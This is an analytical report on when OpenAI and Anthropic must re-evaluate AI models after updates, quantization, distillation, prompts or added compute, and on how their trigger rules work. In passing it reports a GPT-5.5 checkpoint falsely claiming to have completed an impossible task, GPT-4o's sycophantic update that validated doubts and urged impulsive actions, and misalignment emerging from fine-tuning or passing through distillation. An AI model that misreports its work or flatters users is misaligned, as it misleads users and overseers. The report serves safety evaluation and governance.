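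OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 completed 11 of its 15 simulated network attacks (73%) and GPT-5.5 completed 14 (93%). GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had completed 12, including one that GPT-5.4 failed, so scores on this test do not always rise from one model to the next. Behaviour changed less evenly than capabilities. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 a programming task that could not be completed. The checkpoint lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. It showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert action, so a shortened set of tests could easily have left out the one that revealed the lying.

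### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a minor update going wrong concerns behaviour. OpenAI described it in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and again in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. The programmer Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but welcomed the second as much more in-depth.

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model for almost a year, and OpenAI had already made several major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines the promising ones in a single round of post-training, and evaluates the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

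During reinforcement learning, several reward signals and their relative weights determine which answers the model learns to prefer. OpenAI believes that the new changes weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, while users' ratings favoured agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's first account had simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second explanation matters more for testing, because it means that OpenAI could have tested each change thoroughly and still missed their combined effect.

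The update went through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, concentrated on harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI runs trials with users only after its safety checks, so the update had evidently passed these.
- In a small A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and the old one to others, people seemed to like the new version.
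- Expert testers who talked with the model for some time were less comfortable. Some thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its published principles for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. It runs tests for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, only on models that might be at the frontier, and neither account mentions running them on this update. OpenAI released the update because its quantitative results were good, despite the unease of some experts.

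OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not only flattering people but also validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI linked this behaviour to risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

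OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It now promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, saying there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

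OpenAI measured sycophancy for GPT-5 and used the measurement as a reward signal in training. On its offline test, gpt-5-main scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce a change to the style of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, describing its responses as easier to read and better paced, with fewer bullet points. An update of this sort might once have gone out unannounced.

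Neither account of the GPT-4o update gives capability scores from before and after it. A change aimed at personality probably had little effect on the model's skill in biology or hacking, but this cannot be confirmed from the public record. The episode shows that a developer's description of an update as minor is weak evidence of how the updated model will behave.

### Quantization and distillation

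Quantization usually leaves most answers unchanged. Singh found a median disagreement of 12% between compressed models and their originals. At that rate, their accuracy scores can differ by at most 12 points, and only if every disagreement favours the same version. In practice many of the differences cancel out, so a large rise is unlikely on a capability test scored on short answers.

The exceptions are models whose safety depends on very small changes to their weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined models that had been trained further to forget particular texts. When that training also aimed to preserve general usefulness, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight. The training had moved the weights so little that rounding erased many of the changes. A developer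 that removes dangerous knowledge this way, tests the full-precision model and then ships a compressed copy could release the knowledge it thought it had removed. Whether rounding can also undo refusal training probably depends on how far that training moved the weights.

A distilled model, or student, can differ from its teacher in either direction. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can also pick up traits that its training data do not visibly contain. They had a teacher model with a trait such as fondness for a certain animal write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers acquired the trait if it had started from the same base model as the teacher. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. A developer cannot rule this out by reading the distillation data, and has to test the student.

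GPT-5's cyber results give some reason to doubt that a smaller model is always less capable than a larger one, whether or not OpenAI used distillation to make the smaller model. In five simulated attacks with 30 attempts at each, gpt-5-thinking solved nothing unaided, while gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario twice, which could easily be luck. But when the testers supplied a rough plan, the small model solved four of the five scenarios and the large one solved two. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the two models construct solutions differently, with the large one typically working at shorter length. A reversal like this would matter most for a large model only just below the High threshold, because OpenAI ordinarily exempts distilled versions of such a model from additional safety measures.

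### System prompts and tools

A prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal without any further training. Afonin and colleagues (2025, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein) put examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt, and 2% to 17% of the answers were broadly misaligned. Examples of insecure code had no such effect. Tan and colleagues (2025) used a prompting technique during training to cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but certain prompts could bring much of the suppressed behaviour back.

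Prompts can raise measured capability as well. A rough plan helped gpt-5-thinking with two simulated attacks without any change to the model's weights. A general assistant's system prompt is unlikely to contain an attack plan, but one for a specialised security product might include detailed working methods, and the ordinary model's score would then understate the product's capability.

The effect of tools is harder to isolate because developers tend to add tools and retrain the model at the same time. On ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent with web browsing scored higher than gpt-5-thinking, but the agent is a different model, so browsing may account for only part of its lead. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, which covers a product that searches the web and compiles reports, describes how OpenAI ran extra tests for the risks that browsing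 added and trained the model to resist malicious instructions on web pages. Such instructions pose little risk to a model that cannot read web pages, so tests of the model without tools could not have measured that risk.

### More computation with unchanged weights

A developer can also get better performance from the same weights by letting the model work longer or in parallel. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's scores on AISI's cyber tests were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks and at 100 million on simulated networks. The number of attempts also affects the result. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one simulated attack when OpenAI first tested it, then succeeded in one of 30 when OpenAI retested it alongside GPT-5. A model with a one-in-30 chance of success on each attempt has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

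OpenAI sells a "Pro" version of GPT-5.5 that uses extra computation by running the same weights in parallel. On OpenAI's biochemistry test, GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The extra computation added about five times as many percentage points as the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if the score rose by 30% from one model to the next. It measured the rise in percentage points, so Pro's gain of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 was far below the threshold. Measured as a proportion of GPT-5.4's score, the gain was 27%, much closer to the 30% threshold.

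On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the human experts' consensus baseline of 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model run with a different setting, scored 81.67%. The difference had no practical effect because OpenAI was already treating the model as High capability in biology.

A pro version of a model is not always more capable overall. Epoch AI's *o3-pro* gives o3-pro an overall capability score of 147, the same as an OpenAI model of 16 April 2025 that is apparently o3. The pro version scored 8 points higher on a test of reading long stories and 2 points lower on a set of visual puzzles. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3-pro AI model offering increased reliability and tool use* reports that o3-pro's price was ten times that of o3.

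In March 2026, Mahajan and a co-author objected in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They had found the problem after mistakenly running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro, which did much better than they expected and also had no safety results of its own. They guessed that for about two months it had been the strongest available system for dual-use biology tasks.

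Readers pointed out that the practice was older, and the post has since been corrected to trace it back to at least o3-pro. The post also concedes that the pro versions are probably the ordinary models run with software that pursues several lines of reasoning and uses the best one. The published results for each version follow.

| Version | Released | Safety results for the pro setting |
|---|---|---|
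| o3-pro | June 2025 | None of its own; OpenAI referred readers to o3's card |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | August 2025 | Biology |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | None that the critics could find |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None that the critics could find |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Some tests in biology and cybersecurity |

One reader took OpenAI's reasoning to be that if tests have shown the underlying model to be safe even when a malicious user builds software around it, OpenAI's own software cannot make it dangerous. A user can roughly imitate the pro setting by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. Results on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, give this some support. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, as did GPT-5.4 at its highest ordinary setting with ten attempts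 per problem.

The ten-attempt score counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it reflects what a user could achieve only if the user can recognise the right answer. An attacker can usually test an exploit by running it, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols has no such check. A system that picks the best protocol therefore gives the novice help that the ordinary model did not. This is a good reason to measure the pro setting in biology first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

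OpenAI's presumed argument also depends on having tested the ordinary model with as much computation as a determined user could buy, because a test at ordinary settings does not cover Pro. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used software, it gave the model a large amount of computation and let it work for days, so those results probably cover Pro as well.

Other critics had raised the issue when o3-pro came out. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom Mahajan and the co-author quote, argued that the term "system card" exists because the model is not all that matters, and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment, it should have said so and explained why. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro on the charts next to o3. The correction weakens the claim that OpenAI had released an untested new model, but these requests still apply. Mahajan and the co-author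 thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's outer safeguards applied to it too. They could not tell whether OpenAI had tested the setting internally.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published the following month, turns the approach OpenAI took with gpt-5-thinking-pro into a general rule. OpenAI tests the Pro setting separately when it judges that Pro could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. It skipped one set of hacking challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale. The rule is reasonable, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement about which tests it can omit. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI has announced a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra, so the rule will soon apply to a stronger model.

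### Which changes are usually harmless

Moderate quantization and light fine-tuning aimed at conduct usually do little to raise dangerous capability. The largest rise in SecureBio's comparison was 3.2 points, and most scores fell. A developer whose model is 20 points below a threshold can reasonably keep relying on an old capability result after either change, unless the model's safety depends on knowledge that training was supposed to remove. Relying on the old result is harder to justify after further reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. The same is true when a model is already close to a threshold and the computation used to run it increases greatly, even though its weights stay the same.

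No change to a model's weights is reliably harmless to its behaviour. Training on ten examples was enough to remove refusals, and a few dozen training steps turned some large models hostile. OpenAI withdrew a personality update after four days because of sycophancy, although the update had passed its checks. Behavioural tests are mostly automated and cheap, so developers have little excuse for not repeating them after retraining. Choosing the tests is harder, since OpenAI could have detected the sycophancy through testing only if it had thought to measure it.

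Public evidence is thinnest on routine updates to models already in use. The experiments on emergent misalignment measured behaviour and the skill being trained, not the ability to make a pathogen or attack a network, and OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o did not cover capabilities. Most experiments also change one thing at a time, whereas a released model may have had another round of reinforcement learning, a reduction in numerical precision, a new system prompt and access to a browser since its last full test. GPT-4o showed that changes can do harm together even when each looks beneficial separately.

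## The developers' rules for when a model must be tested again

OpenAI wrongly expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so a developer's impression of an update is a poor guide to whether it needs testing. Some developers' safety policies include trigger rules, which state when the developer must evaluate a changed model again. The trigger can be a jump in capability, the passage of time or a change in how people can use the model, and a rule can leave unclear cases to a committee. OpenAI's policy relies mainly on capability and its committee's judgement. Anthropic's has always included a timetable, although what Anthropic must do on it has changed.

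### A jump in capability: OpenAI's rule

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if it might plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report sets out how a deployment could lead to severe harm, what protects against each route to that harm, and how well the protections work. The framework gives four examples of deployments it covers:

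- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company
- an agentic system, even one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier
- a significant change in the conditions under which people use an existing model
- an incremental update or distilled model "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

OpenAI's framework requires a covered model to go through the company's full set of automated capability tests before release. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs slower, more detailed research first. The framework does not require either step for other models.

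Taken alone, the fourth example would exempt an update that produced a large gain OpenAI had expected. The general rule covers expected gains too, if the update has a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. But the rule applies only when no existing Safeguards Report addresses that threshold, which excludes many updates to models that are already dangerous.

In the cyber example, suppose that High begins at 60 and Critical at 90. A model that scored 40 can gain 8 points without coming near 60, so the framework does not cover the update. A model that scored 70 already counts as High and has a Safeguards Report. An update that takes it to 78 reaches no new threshold, so the framework does not cover that update either. OpenAI has to test this model again only if an update has a plausible chance of taking it to 90. This rule works if the safeguards for High are strong enough for every model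 between 60 and 90. If OpenAI assessed them against a model at 70, they may be too weak for one at 85.

The capability condition stops working at the top of the scale. OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the framework's highest level. Once a Safeguards Report addresses Critical cyber risk, no update to Astra can reach a cyber threshold outside that report, however much the model improves at hacking. An update could still qualify because of its biological abilities, its ability to speed up AI research, or a change in how OpenAI deploys it. This makes some sense, because a developer that already assumes the worst about a model's hacking ability learns more from testing the safeguards than from measuring the ability again. But safeguards that contain a model at one level of skill may not contain a more skilled one, so the developer would still want to know about a large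 gain.

A footnote also ordinarily exempts distilled, fine-tuned and quantized versions of a model below High from additional safety measures. Updates to a model already above High are usually covered by an existing Safeguards Report. In both cases, OpenAI has to do more only if it has reason to suspect a large gain in capability.

### Noticing a gain without testing for it

The framework therefore requires OpenAI to measure an update's capabilities only if OpenAI already knows or suspects that the update is unusually capable. This is circular if running the tests is the only way to detect the gain. OpenAI has other sources of information, but each has gaps.

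It runs ordinary product tests on its updates, and a sudden rise in coding skill would be a good reason to suspect a rise in hacking skill. This works as long as dangerous abilities rise with general ones, but they do not always do so. GPT-5.4 completed one fewer simulated network attack than the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex, and an update could as easily get better at attacks while its general scores stayed flat.

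Developers can also anticipate some changes in a model's abilities from the training plan. An engineer who adds a round of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks can suspect, before any test, that hacking ability will rise. The effects of several interacting changes are harder to predict, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update.

Reports from users come after release, and people who discover that a model helps them build a weapon have little reason to tell the developer.

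The surest way to notice a gain is to run the capability tests anyway. OpenAI learned of Astra's jump this way, but it had good reason to test Astra, which was an upcoming frontier model. A routine update to a model already in service might not get the same testing.

OpenAI already has automated evaluations suited to testing frequent updates. According to its framework, the company needs them because advances in reasoning let it release better models more often and with less training than before. If OpenAI ran them on every update to the weights, it would no longer have to guess which updates were unexpectedly capable. It may well do so, but the framework requires the tests only for models that someone has already decided are covered.

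The same document is stricter about computer systems. OpenAI's required security practices for High models include a formal process to ensure that staff authorise, document, test and approve "all modifications to systems, applications, and infrastructure" before deployment. Staff therefore have to test a change to a server, but may not have to repeat any of the tests for severe risks after changing the model's weights. Testing a server is much easier, though, than testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

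A rule based on capability also does not address changes in behaviour. OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o nine days after the date on the new framework. Even if the framework had covered that update, it would have required tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, but not for flattery.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025, and the rewrite of 2026

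Version 2 replaced OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. Two of the changes OpenAI lists affect re-testing. First, it dropped the levels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in how it carried out the policy. A rise in ability that leaves a model below High now has no formal label, so staff get no official sign from the framework that a series of updates is approaching the threshold.

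Second, OpenAI stopped relying on a second run of its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now rightly calls flawed. A model that refuses a question scores nothing on it, so a low score shows that the refusals work on the test questions, not that they would withstand a determined attacker. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately. But the old method produced capability scores for a version closer to the one users received, and the new framework does not require such scores.

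*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of version 2 (2025), promised clearer operational guidance on how the company evaluates its models. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively agrees that the new structure is more sensible, but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The rule on incremental updates is similarly weak because it sets no numerical threshold for "unexpectedly significant" and OpenAI decides what it had expected.

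The framework commits OpenAI to reviewing it at least once a year, and in April 2025 the company expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI is applying tougher safeguards when it scales up post-training, the stage at which many of the changes between a tested checkpoint and a released model occur. OpenAI's 1 September post designating Astra as Critical still linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework it was applying. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework,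 published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, did not replace the Preparedness Framework.

### A jump in capability: Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic first tried to avoid having to notice a gain by measuring what went into a model, in units of effective compute, instead of what came out. A footnote in the current version of its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example in which three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient produce a ninefold effective scale-up.

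Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. According to the policy's changelog, the six-month interval had previously been three months. The changelog lists no change to the fourfold threshold, so that threshold apparently dates from the original policy of September 2023. A developer knows roughly how much computation it has used before it runs any capability test, so the compute rule can trigger a test even if no one has noticed a new ability.

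The rule counts from one comprehensive assessment to the next, and this keeps a series of small steps from escaping it. Suppose Anthropic fully assesses model A and then releases B, C and D, with these invented gains in effective compute:

| Model | Gain over the previous model | Gain over model A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| C | 1.3 times | 3.5 times |
| D | 1.3 times | 4.6 times |

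No single step reaches four, so a rule based on comparing each model with its predecessor would never require a test. Measured from A, the gains multiply to about 4.6, so D needs a comprehensive assessment. The difference grows with the number of releases. Ten steps of 1.3 multiply to almost 14, but a rule based only on the latest step would still never require a test. Measuring from the last full assessment would require one at the sixth step.

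The original policy also required tests to establish a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed should stay below the threshold even if Anthropic scaled it up by a factor of six. Since a new test was due after every fourfold increase, this left a safety margin of a factor of 1.5. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind (policy change log, Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.0 replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model. It kept the fourfold interval, but without a measured buffer, a passing score no longer showed that the model would stay below the threshold until the next test.

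Effective compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, because it gives one figure for a model that may have improved much more at hacking than at biology. Better tools and prompts can also make a finished model more capable without further training. Reasoning models make the problem worse, if OpenAI is right that they gain new abilities with less training than earlier models needed. The six-month condition was meant to catch improvements that the compute figure missed. Outsiders would have had trouble checking either condition, because developers treat the size and cost of their models as trade secrets. Even the external reviewers Anthropic now invites to read its risk reports are not allowed to disclose these details.

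### What replaced the fourfold rule

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, contains no fourfold rule. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which cover many models at once, and commits to analysing an individual model separately in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has publicly analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

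The policy sets no number for "significantly", so Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies. Like OpenAI, it has difficulty knowing that a model is significantly more capable without testing it, since the policy no longer includes a compute figure. When a model does qualify, Anthropic must now publish an analysis of how the model's capabilities and tendencies change the earlier findings, rather than carry out the comprehensive assessment that the 2024 rule required. Anthropic decides which tests the analysis needs.

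The baseline has changed too. Under the old rule, only a comprehensive assessment reset it, but now a much less thorough analysis can, whether it appeared in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. In the example of models B, C and D, if Anthropic had included a short risk analysis in the system cards for B and C, it would now compare D with C, and a gain of 1.3 times would probably not be significant. In Anthropic's favour, each step would at least have a public analysis that outsiders could criticise, which the old rule did not guarantee for steps below the fourfold threshold.

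Anthropic has also used a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the first, for Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Anthropic explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it wanted. Because of the promise, it could write the report without first deciding whether the model had crossed that threshold. A fixed baseline catches a series of small improvements because every later model is compared with the same earlier one, but in time almost every new model would need a report.

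The off-cycle rule's list of risks includes chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research but, unlike OpenAI's, omits cyberattack. AISI's two rounds of tests on Claude Mythos Preview suggested a large improvement in hacking between checkpoints. An improvement confined to hacking might make a model "significantly more capable" in general, but the policy has no separate threshold for it. The triggers also refer to public and internal deployment, and a release to selected partners, such as the one through Project Glasswing, is not clearly either.

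### Elapsed time

A time limit is the easiest trigger to apply, because nobody has to measure the model or agree on how much it has changed. It is also the easiest for outsiders to check. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its most recent round three days late.

Anthropic doubled the interval to six months instead of trying to keep to the three-month limit more strictly. Its stated reason is that the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods. The disclosure gives this some support, since some of the evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A score from such a rushed test may be too low, and a developer that repeats these tests every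 three months will keep getting reassuring results that it can't rely on.

But models can improve more between tests when the interval is longer. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the cyber tasks that leading models can complete become about 1.6 times as long in three months and about 2.4 times as long in six. Anthropic could instead have kept the three-month interval and employed more evaluators, or run quick tests every three months and slow ones every six. The poor elicitation was a better reason to change the rule than the missed deadline, which was a weak one because a delay of three days does not show that the right interval is twice as long.

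The two conditions in the 2024 rule partly made up for each other's weaknesses. If effective compute grew ninefold in a year, the rate in Anthropic's illustration, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month condition would normally come first. If progress were twice as fast, which in the same illustration means an 81-fold increase in a year, a fourfold increase would take less than four months, and the compute condition would bring the next assessment forward, which a timetable alone could not do. Google DeepMind's safety buffer is also measured in effective compute and time.

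Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers some internal models and every model publicly deployed as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. This rule is broader than either of the capability rules because it includes any update to a released model, however small. For each model, the report must give the evaluation results, the safeguards in place and Anthropic's assessment of the remaining risk.

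Under this schedule, a released model can go months without appearing in a Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic releases a model on 2 June and publishes a report on 1 July with a coverage date of 1 June. The next report could appear as late as 1 January, seven months after people began using the model. If Anthropic withdrew the model before the next coverage date, no Risk Report would have to include it. A system card would normally fill part of this gap, and a large enough gain in capability would require a separate analysis. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that it would not have to work very recent changes into a report at short notice. This probably makes the reports more careful, but they leave out the newest updates.

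A Risk Report also does not have to involve new tests. The policy requires Anthropic to document evaluations for each covered model, but lets it analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The policy does not specify which checkpoint the results must come from or how recent they must be. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2, and covers the other models in about a page near the end. One limitation the chapter lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would be most dangerous in models that a report assesses by their similarity to others.

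OpenAI's framework sets no interval for retesting models already in service. It commits the company to watching for better elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. Outsiders could therefore spend a year finding better ways to use a released model, and OpenAI would have to retest it only if the company decided that the new techniques mattered.

### A change in deployment

A developer always knows when it has given a model a new tool or let customers fine-tune it, so a trigger based on such a decision doesn't depend on noticing a change in capability. OpenAI's framework covers a significant change in how an existing model is deployed if the change makes the old Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features.

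To apply this rule, a developer compares the assumptions behind the old reports with the new conditions. Suppose a Safeguards Report relies on the model's refusals to stop people from getting help with weapons. That assumption becomes doubtful once customers can fine-tune the model, since Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. The old capability results may also be out of date. OpenAI tries to test a model the way a capable attacker would use it, which can include fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. Tests that were thorough enough for a model behind an ordinary interface would therefore be inadequate once attackers could run the same weights on their own computers.

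The rule's weakness is that OpenAI decides which features are significant. A browser, a longer memory, a connection to e-mail and a larger computing budget might each look minor, and a developer that assessed them one at a time could end up with a product very different from the one it had tested. Features can't be multiplied together like the increases in Anthropic's fourfold rule, because nobody has a common unit for measuring them. OpenAI could still account for accumulated changes by comparing each new configuration with the last one it fully tested instead of with the previous release. Its rule for Pro settings depends on the same kind of judgement.

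Anthropic takes a lighter approach to changes in safeguards. It must either keep the protections it describes in a Risk Report or record any noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. It also commits to trying hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. The policy does not require a new test before a change takes effect, so outsiders may not learn of a weakened safeguard until several months later. Under OpenAI's framework, if the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, even if it has changed nothing itself.

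OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides development into research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to the public. The company evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model can advance to the next. Such a rule is hard to overlook because the model cannot reach employees or customers until someone has reviewed it. It also suits a model that changes during development, because the review before public release can take account of training done after the review for internal use.

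A model that is already public has no further stage to enter, so the stage rule requires new reviews of an update only if OpenAI sends the updated version back through the earlier stages. If OpenAI instead treats the update as a change to a model that has already passed, the need for new reviews depends on whether the gain in capability was unexpectedly significant.

### The judgement of a committee

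Words such as "significant" and "plausible" leave many cases unclear, and each company has chosen people to decide them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, normally for one-year terms. Leadership can act without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under the stage reviews of November 2026, OpenAI says only that the group "may" review the company's determinations.

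At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust need to approve the report themselves only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

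A committee can consider evidence that no formula would include, such as an expert tester's unease. It can also correct for a badly chosen measure. GPT-5.5 Pro's gain on OpenAI's biochemistry test was 8 points or 27%, depending on the calculation. A sensible reviewer would ask what the gain meant in practice instead of arguing over which calculation the rule intended. After reviewing where it had fallen short of its own policy in the first year, Anthropic similarly concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking compliance.

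The Safety Advisory Group can only rule on updates that are referred to it, so someone on the product team has to recognise that an update might be covered by the rules. The updates most likely to be missed are those that seem too minor to mention. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, which gives them a way to question a decision, but there may be no results to request for an update that nobody referred.

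Flexible rules also make failures harder to see. Anthropic could report that it had missed its deadline by three days because the policy contained a deadline. If it now wrongly decided that a new model was not "significantly more capable" than the last, it would miss no date and exceed no numerical threshold, so outsiders would have little evidence of the mistake. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the rewritten policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

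Anthropic has added some outside checks. About once a year, it commissions another organisation to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review could establish whether a Risk Report came out within six months, but it does not examine whether the company's substantive judgements were right. External reviewers do examine the reasoning in a Risk Report, but their review is compulsory only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the definition of "highly capable" a very high bar. For an ordinary update, then, employees of the company that wants to release it decide whether a new analysis is necessary. The same is true at OpenAI.

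The main triggers, including those that Anthropic has since replaced, are as follows.

| Kind of trigger | Developer and date of rule | Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report addresses; for incremental updates, an unexpectedly significant gain | Without testing, nobody may notice the gain |
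| Capability | Anthropic, October 2024 (replaced) | A fourfold rise in effective compute since the last comprehensive assessment | Ability can rise with little extra training |
| Capability | Anthropic, July 2026 | A publicly deployed model is significantly more capable than all those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | No number defines "significantly", and a brief analysis can reset the baseline |
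| Time | Anthropic, September 2023 (replaced) | Three months between evaluations | Teams rush the tests |
| Time | Anthropic, October 2024 (replaced) | Six months of accumulated post-training enhancements | Models can improve a great deal in six months |
| Time | Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months | The report can rely on old tests |
| Deployment | OpenAI, April 2025 | A significant change that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable | Minor changes can add up |
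| Deployment | OpenAI, November 2026 | A model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release | An update to a public model may not pass through the stages again |
| Committee | OpenAI, April 2025 | It is unclear whether the framework covers a model | Someone has to refer the case |

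## What the law requires after a model is modified

Since 2025, the European Union and three American states have adopted legal rules that apply when a developer modifies an advanced model. A developer cannot drop these rules the way Anthropic could drop its fourfold rule, which it had written itself. Under the European rules, a developer may have to complete a new risk assessment before it releases the modified version. The state laws require a public report on a "substantially modified" model but do not prescribe particular tests, and they largely let the developer decide which modifications are substantial.

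### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could do large-scale harm to public health, security or society. The article does not specify when a developer must repeat an evaluation.

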